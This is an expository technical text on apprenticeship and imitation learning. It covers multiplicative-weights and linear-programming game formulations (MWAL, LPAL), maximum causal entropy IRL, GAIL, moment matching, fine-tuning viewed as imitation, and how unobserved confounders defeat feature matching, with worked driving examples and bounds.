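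In a repeated game, a player chooses among n rows instead of forecasters, and each row has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The player picks row i with probability proportional to a weight W(i), which starts at 1. After each round, the player multiplies W(i) by β^(loss of row i), where β is a constant below 1. Regret is the player's average loss minus that of the best single row in hindsight. Freund and Schapire proved that with T rounds and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / T)), the regret is at most

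Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T

This approaches 0 as T grows, and it depends only on the logarithm of the number of rows.

In apprenticeship learning, the adversary uses this rule because it has only k rows to track, while the learner has many columns. The learner only needs to find the best column against the current weights, which is an ordinary planning problem.

### MWAL, line by line

Syed and Schapire called the resulting algorithm Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL). It takes a model of the environment, the features and an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and runs for T rounds. (T alone is the number of rounds here, while T(s′ | s, a) is still a transition probability.)

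1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
2. Define the scaled payoff of feature i as g(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
3. Give every feature the weight W(i) = 1.
4. In each round, divide the weights by their total to get w.
5. Plan for the reward w·φ(s), which gives a policy π.
6. Compute the feature expectations μ(π).
7. Multiply each W(i) by β^g(i), using those feature expectations, and start the next round at step 4.
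8. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each round's policy probability 1/T.

Step 2 rescales the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations because the multiplicative-weights rule needs numbers between 0 and 1. A feature's expectation lies between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), so two policies can differ by up to 2/(1−γ) in either direction. Multiplying the difference by 1−γ, adding 2 and dividing by 4 gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the learner and the expert have the same expectation for that feature.

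As an example, let k = 2, T = 50 and γ = 0.9, which makes β about 0.857. Suppose the planner's first policy is ahead of the expert by 4 on feature 1 and behind by 2 on feature 2. The scaled payoffs are

g(1) = (0.1 × 4 + 2)/4 = 0.60,  g(2) = (0.1 × (−2) + 2)/4 = 0.45

The weights become 0.857^0.60 ≈ 0.912 and 0.857^0.45 ≈ 0.933. Dividing each by their sum moves w from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.494, 0.506), so the next round's reward puts slightly more emphasis on the feature where the learner lags. If the planner kept returning the same policy, w would reach about (0.24, 0.76) after 50 rounds, but the planner usually switches to another policy before then.

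In the small environment with a game value of 0.2, the planner returns the policy at (1, 3) when the weight on feature 1 is below 0.6. That policy does worse than the expert on feature 1, so the weight rises. Above 0.6 the planner returns the policy at (3, 0), and the weight falls again. In a long run with β close to 1, the weights w stay near (0.6, 0.4), and the planner returns (1, 3) about 2/5 of the time and (3, 0) about 3/5 of the time, which are the optimal proportions.

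### Why the average policy is nearly optimal

The proof has a part about the adversary's regret and a part about the game. *The Multiplicative Weights Update method* gets the regret bound from the total weight Φ = Σᵢ W(i), which starts at k. Let Lₜ = Σᵢ wₜ(i) gₜ(i) be the adversary's loss in round t. Since β^x ≤ 1 − (1−β)x for x between 0 and 1, a round shrinks the total to at most

Φ(1 − (1−β)Lₜ) ≤ Φ exp(−(1−β)Lₜ)

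After T rounds the total is therefore at most k·exp(−(1−β) Σₜ Lₜ). It is also at least as large as any single weight, and the weight of feature i is β raised to the power Σₜ gₜ(i). Taking logarithms gives, for every feature i,

(1−β) Σₜ Lₜ ≤ ln k + ln(1/β) Σₜ gₜ(i)

With the chosen β, this means that the adversary's average loss is at most Δ above the average of gₜ(i), for any i.

The learner plays its best reply in every round, and by the minimax theorem the best reply to any weights earns at least the game value. The average of Lₜ is therefore at least the game value, in scaled units. The final mixture gives each round's policy the same probability, so the average of gₜ(i) over the rounds is the mixture's scaled payoff on feature i. So even on its worst feature, the mixture falls short of the game value by at most Δ.

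Syed and Schapire's theorem puts this in the original units and adds the cost of estimating the expert's behavior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

if the number of rounds and the number m of demonstrations satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²),  m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is at most ε/3. It has to be smaller if the planner is inexact, the computed feature expectations are approximate, the demonstrations are cut short, or the features can't express the true reward exactly. If ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the allowed error is a tenth of the largest possible value, and T is about 9,300 with 10 features and about 28,000 with 1,000 features.

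These numbers look too low. Step 2 divides payoffs by 4/(1−γ), so the regret has to be multiplied by the same amount at the end. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) rescales similarly, dividing payoffs that range from −B to B by 2B. The full proof of the MWAL theorem in Syed's *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010) multiplies the regret by 1/(1−γ) and omits the 4. Restoring it makes the required number of rounds 16 times larger, or roughly 150,000 and 450,000. With the 4 included, the 50 rounds of the worked example guarantee little, since Δ is 0.18 in scaled units, which is 7.2 in the original ones.

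Restoring the 4 does not change how MWAL's number of rounds grows with the number of features, k, which is where MWAL has an advantage over the projection algorithm. If the expert's averages are known exactly, 64 features and a target of ε = 0.01/(1−γ) require about 1.3 million rounds with the 4 restored, compared with 8.6 million for projection. The gap widens as k grows, because MWAL's bound grows with log k and projection's with k log k. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) traces this improvement to the analysis of mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that includes multiplicative weights. However, a smaller ε requires many more rounds of MWAL, since the number grows with 1/ε². The away-step method of Zahavy and colleagues needs only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, although its constant depends on the environment.

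The theorem also requires far fewer demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's does. With 1,000 features, ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, it requires about 19,000 instead of 2.1 million. Syed and Schapire don't count this as an advantage of their algorithm, because they believe the same analysis would work for projection. Because the weights add up to 1, an error of at most ε in each feature causes an error of at most ε in value, so the individual errors don't have to shrink as features are added.

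### The fast driver and the bad driver

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

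| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm matched both experts to the printed precision, including their faults, while MWAL improved on both. The last row comes from a version of MWAL that needs no demonstrations. Setting μ_E = 0 makes the learner maximize its worst feature total instead of its worst margin over an expert. The guarantee becomes V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is the value of this new game. The resulting driver goes as fast as it can without risking a collision or leaving the road.

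MWAL got the same results with the bad expert as with no expert at all, and the demonstrations had no visible effect on its driving. The improvement came from what the designer had put into the features, so beating such an expert mostly shows that the designer knew better than the expert did.

The fast expert is harder to ignore. No policy is faster, so if the adversary put all the weight on speed, any slower learner would score worse than the expert. MWAL therefore drives at top speed and avoids the collisions it can, but it still has one every two seconds. Although few people would call this good driving, it is the cautious choice if speed might be all that matters.

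It also means that the game value is exactly 0 with the fast expert. The theorem guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the expert, so a learner that crashed just as often would satisfy it. Collisions probably fell by more than half because MWAL's weights shrink but never reach zero. Every policy it plans is therefore optimal for a reward that penalizes collisions, and if two policies are equally fast and keep to the road equally well, the planner picks the one with fewer crashes.

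Syed's thesis, *Hybrid Machine Learning Algorithms*, develops this into a theory of how the algorithm breaks ties. It compares two bad drivers who crash equally often, only one of whom stays on the road. That driver is plainly better, but the game's objective can't separate the two because their worst feature is the same. A lexicographic solution makes the worst margin as large as possible, then the second worst as large as the first allows, and so on. Syed proved that multiplicative weights converges to such a solution if no two margins in the solution are equal, and that it can fail to otherwise. The fast-driver test doesn't meet this condition, because the margins for speed and for staying on the road are both 0. The theory may still help explain the result, but the proof doesn't cover it.

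### Solving the game with one linear program

The number of deterministic policies is what rules out an ordinary linear program for the game matrix. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* avoids the problem by using the occupancy measure as the unknown. A policy's feature expectations are sums over its occupancy measure ρ, so the whole game becomes: choose ρ and a number B to make B as large as possible, subject to

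B ≤ Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) φᵢ(s) − μ_E(i)  for every feature i

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ ρ(s′, a) T(s | s′, a)  for every state s

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

The first line caps B at the learner's smallest margin over the expert. The second requires the discounted visits to each state to equal the visits that start there plus the discounted arrivals. Any ρ that satisfies the last two lines is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, which the learner recovers as π(a | s) = ρ(s, a)/Σₐ ρ(s, a). The largest possible B is the game value. This program has one variable for each state-action pair and one for B, whereas the matrix had a column for every policy.

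The program, called LPAL, has the same performance guarantee as MWAL and was much faster on gridworlds. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 features, LPAL took 589 seconds to reach 95 percent of the expert's value, compared with 1,470 for the fastest version of MWAL. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds. MWAL needs few extra rounds as the number of features, k, grows, but it must compute all k feature expectations in every round. However, LPAL requires the full table of transition probabilities, while MWAL can use any planning or reinforcement learning method that handles the environment.

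The experts in the grids were optimal. In the driving simulator, the 2008 paper tested three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the others, and averaged the results over 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights.

| What the expert does best | Expert's value | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

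(With weights that add up to 1, no policy could average more than about 6.7 here, so the weights in this test evidently weren't normalized. The comparison between columns still stands.)

LPAL and MWAL both beat the expert, MWAL by a wider margin. Since each expert is unbeatable on one feature, the game value is 0 and many policies tie as solutions. LPAL's linear program may return any of them. The paper attributes LPAL's weaker result to breaking these ties poorly, and Syed speculates that MWAL does better because of its lexicographic behavior. A designer who suspects that the expert is far from optimal has reason to accept MWAL's longer running time.

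### What if the signs are wrong?

The guarantee that the learner won't do worse than the expert depends on the designer having the signs of the hidden weights right. Suppose both features in the small environment are harmful, with hidden weights of −0.5 each, but the designer believes they are good. MWAL seeks as much of both as possible and settles at (2.2, 1.2), which has a value of −1.7, compared with the expert's −1.5. Matching would also have given the learner −1.5, because it doesn't use the signs. Syed and Schapire call their results a strict improvement on Abbeel and Ng's, but their comparison leaves out this risk.

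When the sign of a feature's weight is in doubt, their remedy is to include the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. A learner that is ahead by 0.2 on the original is then behind by 0.2 on the copy, and the adversary will put all the weight on the copy. The learner can avoid losing only by matching the expert exactly on that feature. If every feature has a negated copy, the game value is 0 and MWAL only mimics the expert, as projection does. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* describes MWAL as an algorithm for minimizing the largest gap between learner and expert in either direction, which fits this version but not the one without negated copies, which can beat the expert.

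A single doubtful feature brings the game value down to 0, because the adversary can always choose it. The learner may still gain on the other features. If only feature 2 is doubtful in the small environment, the learner has to hold it at 1, but it can raise feature 1 from 2 to 2.33 by mixing (3, 0) and (1, 3). The theorem doesn't guarantee this gain, because every policy with feature 2 at 1 and feature 1 at 2 or more is tied, so the outcome again depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

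Getting the sign right is also a strong requirement, because the sign has to hold over the feature's whole range. With the speed feature as defined, the true reward for highway driving can never fall as speed rises, except through collisions or leaving the road. A designer who thinks some speeds are too fast in themselves needs a different feature.

Rescaling the features can also change the solution of the game, as Syed shows after asking whether measuring speed in kilometers per hour instead of miles per hour would make the learner drive faster. For the driver with no expert and γ = 0.9, safe driving at medium speed earns 5 for collisions, 5 for staying on the road and 7.5 for speed. If the designer let the first two features run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 1/2, the totals would be 10, 10 and 7.5. Speed would then be the worst feature, and the learner could improve its worst case by driving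 fast some of the time and accepting a few crashes. The designer doesn't have to choose exact weights, but choosing the scale of each feature has part of the same effect. Syed proved that lexicographic solutions withstand some of these changes, provided that features tied for the worst margin are rescaled together and the others stay above them.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) criticizes both LPAL's assumption about signs and its adversary, which can choose a reward that completely contradicts the demonstrations. A driver who hits a car every second evidently doesn't care much about collisions, yet LPAL and MWAL both guard against the possibility that only collisions matter. If the expert is competent, this ignores evidence about the reward. The harm is limited when the signs are right, because the learner still does about as well as the expert under the expert's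 own reward and loses only the chance of a larger gain. If the expert is incompetent, ignoring the apparent preferences is what protects the learner. The 2020 paper compared its method with a version of LPAL that allows weights of either sign, but that change removes the knowledge that lets LPAL beat an expert.

### When the environment is also unknown

All of this assumes that the learner has a model of the environment to plan with. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's trajectories. It uses these estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often and treats every other pair as leading to a dead state, so the planner gains nothing by choosing one.

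With enough demonstrations, this adds an error of only order ε to the guarantee, but the number required now depends on the size of the environment. Its leading term grows with |S|³|A|/ε³, and |S|³|A| is 5 million for 100 states and 5 actions. The learner also loses much of its ability to outperform a bad expert, because it can improve on the expert only by recombining things the expert did often. The bad driver never left the lowest speed, so recordings of that driver don't show what happens at medium speed, and a learner restricted to them couldn't have found the policy in the table.

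Confounded demonstrations would also make the estimated transition probabilities wrong, a problem that a later causal version of MWAL tries to deal with.

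## How did later methods extend feature matching?

The projection algorithm and MWAL play the same game with different sets of rewards. Write V_r(π) for the value of policy π under reward r, and C for the set of rewards the adversary can choose from. The learner looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over r in C of [ V_r(π) − V_r(π_E) ]

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) puts both algorithms in this form. In Abbeel and Ng's version, C contains w·φ for every w of Euclidean length at most 1. The adversary's best reply then gives the learner a payoff of −‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂, so the learner can do no better than match the expert's feature expectations. In Syed and Schapire's version, C contains only rewards with nonnegative weights, so the learner can sometimes outperform the expert. Most later methods keep this game and change either C or how the two sides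 play.

### The most random policy that matches

Matching usually leaves many policies to choose from. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, picks the one that randomizes its actions most. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from a constrained problem:

maximize H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | π ]  subject to  μ(π) = μ_E

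H(π) is the causal entropy, which grows as the policy spreads its choices more evenly. A standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price on violating it, called a Lagrange multiplier. With one multiplier θᵢ for each feature, the problem becomes

min over θ of max over π of [ H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E) ]

This is the same game with a bonus for randomness. The multipliers act as reward weights, because θ·μ(π) is the value of π under the reward θ·φ. For a fixed θ, the best policy comes from a softened form of planning:

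Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q. The soft version gives every action some probability, with higher probability for better actions, so an expert's occasional mistake doesn't rule out a reward function.

The gradient with respect to θ is the difference in feature expectations, μ(π) − μ_E. Each round therefore updates the weights with a small step size η:

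θ ← θ + η(μ_E − μ(π))

Here the weights accumulate all past shortfalls and settle at values that explain the expert's behavior, whereas the projection algorithm's weights were only the current shortfall and shrank to zero.

In a small example, the learner makes a single decision with one feature, speed, which is 0 for slow, 0.5 for medium and 1 for fast. If the expert's average speed is 0.75, the fitted weight is about 1.67, and the learner drives slowly 11.6 percent of the time, at medium speed 26.8 percent and fast 61.6 percent. If the expert's average is 0.5, the weight is 0 and the learner picks each speed a third of the time, even if the expert always drove at medium speed.

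Causal entropy differs from the entropy of whole trajectories when outcomes are random. An earlier method maximized trajectory entropy, and its extension to random environments weights each trajectory by its probability times e^(total reward). In a variant of Gleave and Toyer's example, a safe route earns 5, while a shortcut earns 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise ends in a crash worth −100. The successful shortcut gets a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 and the safe route e⁵ ≈ 148, so the formula predicts that about 60 percent of trips are successful shortcuts. This is unrealistic because the agent can choose the shortcut but not whether it succeeds. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the actions, given what the agent knows when it acts, and the resulting policy almost never takes the shortcut.

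With linear rewards and unlimited data, the same updates also maximize the likelihood of the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two objectives differ when the number of demonstrations is finite and transitions are random. The likelihood then has an extra term that depends on the random transitions in the demonstrations. This term can make the likelihood nonconvex and hard to optimize, while the game stays convex.

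### From features to occupancy measures

The speed example also shows what a short feature list can cost. If the true reward is for medium speed alone, an expert who always drives at medium speed earns it every time, and the matching learner earns it a third of the time. Ho and Ermon dropped the feature list and let the adversary choose any function r(s, a), subject to a convex penalty ψ(r). The learner then maximizes

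min over r of [ H(π) + V_r(π) − V_r(π_E) + ψ(r) ]

Each value is a sum over an occupancy measure, so V_r(π) − V_r(π_E) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) r. Taking H(π) outside, the minimum over r is

H(π) − max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] = H(π) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π)

That maximum is the value of ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ. The reward no longer appears, and the learner only has to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's, with ψ determining how to measure the distance.

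Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same policy as matching occupancy measures. Entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure and the penalty is convex, so the game has a saddle point, which is a reward and a policy that are each optimal given the other. Inverse reinforcement learning finds that reward first and then the policy, while matching occupancy measures finds the policy directly.

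With no penalty, the adversary can assign unlimited loss to any mismatch, so the learner must match ρ_E exactly. This is impractical with few demonstrations because most state-action pairs never occur in them, and the learner could never visit those pairs. A penalty of zero inside C and infinity outside gives the objective of the projection algorithm or MWAL, with an entropy bonus.

### The discriminator

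Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is Ho and Ermon's choice of penalty between these extremes. It requires positive rewards and sets ψ(r) to the expert's expected total of r − log(1 − e^(−r)). To see what this does, write D(s, a) = e^(−r(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1. The expert's log D terms cancel, and the distance becomes

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over D of [ E_π log D(s, a) + E_{π_E} log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

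Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner instead of the expert. The best discriminator outputs D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E measure how often the learner and the expert visit the pair, and the learner's reward is −log D. If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert does, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore shifts toward pairs it visits less often than the expert does. Once the two match, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere, so the final reward carries no information about the expert's goals. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a family of such methods, which differ in the function that turns ρ_E/ρ_π into a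 reward.

In practice, the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. The algorithm runs the current policy, adjusts the discriminator to separate the new trajectories from the demonstrations, adjusts the policy slightly to earn more reward, and repeats. It needs an environment in which to run the policy, but not a table of transition probabilities. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a classifier can't distinguish from real ones.

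Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on the true rewards. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavior cloning never passed 60 percent. Versions of feature matching and of Syed and Schapire's game did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. Although GAIL saves demonstrations, it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

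Unlike MWAL, GAIL does not give the learner a chance to outperform the expert. GAIL's adversary can reward anything the expert does more often than the learner, including collisions, so the learner does best by copying the expert's faults too.

### Small steps on both sides

MWAL and the projection algorithm solve a complete planning problem in every round. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* instead makes a small policy update each round. In each state, the update multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value, which amounts to running multiplicative weights over actions. The adversary raises the reward of state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert and lowers it for the others. A bonus for rarely visited pairs makes the learner explore.

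With N demonstrations and K practice episodes of T steps each, the learner's average shortfall per episode, under the least favorable reward, is at most of order

√(T⁴|S|²|A|/K) + √(T³|S||A|/N)

The first term shrinks with practice. The second depends only on the demonstrations, so no amount of practice makes up for having too few.

The same paper tested neural versions on simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations each. An adversary restricted to linear rewards did almost as well as one with a neural network, and both beat GAIL. This held with either of two policy optimizers, so the earlier failure of linear rewards on the ant task may have been due more to training details than to the limited range of rewards they can express. The comparison put GAIL at a disadvantage on the humanoid task, where it had fewer demonstrations and less training than Ho and Ermon had given it.

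### What matching protects against

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) addresses why a learner should match whole trajectories rather than just predict actions. It sorts imitation methods by which averages, or moments, they match, and measures success by the imitation gap, the expert's expected reward minus the learner's. One way to write the gap compares total rewards along the expert's and learner's trajectories, as GAIL and feature matching do. Another uses a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, to write it as a sum over the states the expert visits, comparing the long-run value of the expert's action with that of the learner's in each state.

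The second form does not require the learner to practice, but a long-run value can be as large as the number of steps T, so a matching error of ε per step can compound as it does in behavior cloning. If the expert can answer questions, the learner can make a third comparison, in the states it reaches itself. The learner's total loss then depends on h, the most that one wrong action could lose if the expert took over afterwards.

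| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case gap, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | An environment to practice in | εT |
| Long-run values in the expert's states | Nothing | εT² |
| The expert's long-run values in the learner's states | An environment and an expert to question | εhT |

Swamy and colleagues also proved that the first two bounds are tight, using examples such as a cliff where one wrong step traps the learner permanently. If a driver can recover from any mistake within a few steps, h is small and questioning the expert is nearly as safe as matching rewards. For the same ε, matching rewards has the best bound in the table, but ε may differ between rows. A given ε is harder to reach when matching rewards, because comparing rewards along trajectories reveals differences in where the learner ends up as well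 as in what it does.

Recent theory bounds how much data such a match requires. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize the adversary for large rewards and the learner for straying from a reference policy. After K practice episodes with N demonstrations, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, compared with the 1/√K and 1/√N of earlier algorithms for similarly general problems. However, this error includes the penalties, at fixed strengths, so it isn't the ordinary imitation gap. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that reducing the ordinary gap to ε can require at least on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations when the expert's results vary, even if the learner can practice, so the faster rate can't carry over to ordinary imitation in general.

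### Starting from a guess at the reward

GAIL enlarges the set of possible rewards until the learner can only imitate the expert. Other work narrows the set using what the designer knows. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) takes a rough guess at the reward from the designer and penalizes the adversary for moving away from it. With no penalty, this is the usual game, while a very large penalty keeps the adversary at the guess, so the learner plans for that reward and ignores the expert.

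Between these extremes, the demonstrations correct the guess. This is useful when the expert is imperfect, because the expert's behavior alone might suggest a strange reward. In Junca and Leiva's numerical experiments, the penalty made an important difference to both the rewards and the policies. But they seek a policy that does at least as well as the expert under the learned reward. If the guess is badly wrong and the penalty is high, such a policy may still do poorly under the true reward.

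### Learning to answer from correct demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on questions paired with good answers, usually by maximizing the likelihood of those answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat fine-tuning as apprenticeship learning with a single decision, in which the question is the state and the whole answer is the action. A math problem may have millions of correct write-ups, and the learner needs to produce only one. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite set C of candidates, but assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

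Maximizing likelihood can fail under this assumption. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one candidate reward only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first is the true reward, so every demonstration answers 0. Among policies that give only correct answers under some candidate, one that maximizes likelihood must answer 0 to the questions in the data. It may still answer 1 to every new question, because the second candidate also fits the data and likelihood doesn't depend on questions outside it.

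Maximum likelihood can still select the wrong reward when each policy must spread its answers evenly over those its reward accepts. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20, while a false candidate accepts answers 1 to 10. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. The false candidate's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10 and the true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/11, so the false candidate has the higher likelihood, even though its policy is right only one time in ten.

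The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose resembles MWAL, with each candidate reward in the role of a feature. For demonstrators who are always correct, it works like this:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, output the answer with the largest total weight of candidates that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer and discard every candidate that rejects it.
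4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, yet it makes at most log₂|C| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. The total weight can't grow, because the candidates that accept the demonstrated answer never outweigh those that accept the learner's choice. Step 3 never eliminates the true reward, whose weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |C|.

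To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its past policies at random, much as MWAL does. With m correct demonstrations, it then falls short of the best possible value by at most

(16 log|C| + 12 log(2/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a shortfall of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, a softer update competes with the demonstrator's own value, and the required number grows as 1/ε² in the worst case. Syed and Schapire's analysis, adapted to this setting, gives the slower rate in both cases.

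The method isn't yet a practical replacement for fine-tuning. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, which is impossible if the candidates are all the settings of a reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters. The bound would also require about seven trillion demonstrations in that case. The examples do show that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward even when it cannot match the distribution of answers.

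Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that maximizing likelihood over a class of policies is equivalent to the entropy-regularized game in which the candidate rewards are multiples of log π(a | s). Likelihood training and the method of Joshi and colleagues therefore differ mainly in which candidate rewards they consider. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derived a related result for fine-tuning language models, extracted the implied reward for each word fragment, and used it to improve the fine-tuned models.

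### Only recorded variables enter the comparison

Feature expectations, occupancy measures, discriminator scores and moments are all computed from the variables in the recordings. Suppose the driver changes lanes only to avoid standing water, which the recordings omit. A learner that, at any given gap, changes lanes equally often whether or not there is water can produce the same records of gaps and lane changes. Even a perfect discriminator would output 1/2 for every pair of gap and action, although the learner drives through much more water. A richer set of rewards doesn't help, because a learner can't evaluate moments that depend on a context it doesn't observe, as *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out.

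## What goes wrong when the expert acts on something the learner cannot see?

A learner can reproduce every frequency in the recordings and still get only half the expert's reward. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that involves a single driving decision and can be checked by hand.

A drone films a highway. The film shows whether a driver accelerates, X, and the speeds and positions of the surrounding cars, simplified here to one variable, Z. It does not record a car horn, U₁, or the wind, U₂. Each of these is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both affect the traffic, and Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The driver hears the horn and sets X = U₁. The reward Y is 1 when X equals U₁ and 0 otherwise, so the driver always gets a reward of 1.

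| Horn U₁ | Wind U₂ | Traffic Z | Driver's X | Reward if X = 0 | Reward if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four combinations of Z and X are equally common in the film. A learner that sees only Z can reproduce these frequencies exactly by tossing a coin. But the coin matches the horn only half the time, so the learner earns 0.5 on average.

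Every other policy based on Z also earns 0.5. When Z is 0, the horn and the wind are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, so accelerating is right half the time. Accelerating is also right half the time when Z is 1. Neither knowing the reward formula nor using a better algorithm would help, because the limit comes from what the learner can see.

In most problems, the learner's observations carry some information about the hidden variable, and exact matching then earns less than the learner could. Suppose the wind blows only one time in ten, so that Z agrees with the horn 90 percent of the time. A learner that always set X = Z would earn 0.9. The expert's recorded choices also agree with Z 90 percent of the time, so an exact clone sets X = Z with probability 0.9 and earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The missing horn accounts for 0.1 of the 0.18 imitation gap, and copying the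 expert's apparent randomness accounts for the other 0.08.

### The step that fails in the matching argument

We can split both average rewards by the recorded variables. For the expert,

E[Y] = Σₓ,𝓏 P(x, z) E[Y | x, z]

and for the learner,

E[Y | do(π)] = Σₓ,𝓏 P(z) π(x | z) E[Y | do(x), z]

Matching makes P(z) π(x | z) equal to P(x, z). In the proofs for feature matching, the two totals are then equal because both sums use the same reward function. Using the same function is valid only if E[Y | x, z] = E[Y | do(x), z], meaning that the average reward for a recorded combination doesn't depend on who chose the action. In the horn example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5 for every x and z. The horn has sounded when the driver accelerates, but it may not have when the learner does.

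Inferring the reward doesn't help. Even if the film had included the rewards, they would be 1 for every combination of X and Z. As Ruan and colleagues point out, a learner that uses these values as its reward function will rate all policies equally good, and the apparent gap between any policy and the expert's will be 0.

The causal diagram shows why the learner is misled whether it uses Z or ignores it. Ignoring Z leaves the backdoor path X ← U₁ → Z → Y open. Conditioning on Z blocks that path but opens another, X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, because Z is a collider on it.

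Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows for some error when the features can't express the reward, but here that allowance is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The best approximation to Y using only Z and X is the constant 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. For a single decision, the allowance is twice that error, or 1, which is the full range of the reward.

### Why more recordings do not help

Very different situations can produce the same P(x, z), so a longer film would not help the learner in the example. It would only improve the estimate of P(x, z), which the learner already matches exactly.

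Ruan and colleagues also describe a version without confounding, in which the driver ignores the traffic and accelerates at random. The reward is 1 when X differs from Z, and the driver earns 0.5 on average. If the learner knows the general form of the reward, inverse reinforcement learning finds the policy of accelerating exactly when Z is 0, which earns 1.

The film is statistically identical in both versions, with each combination of Z and X appearing a quarter of the time. The learner therefore cannot tell from any amount of film whether it can earn twice as much as the expert or only half as much. It needs other information, such as sound from a microphone in the car or reliable knowledge of what drivers react to.

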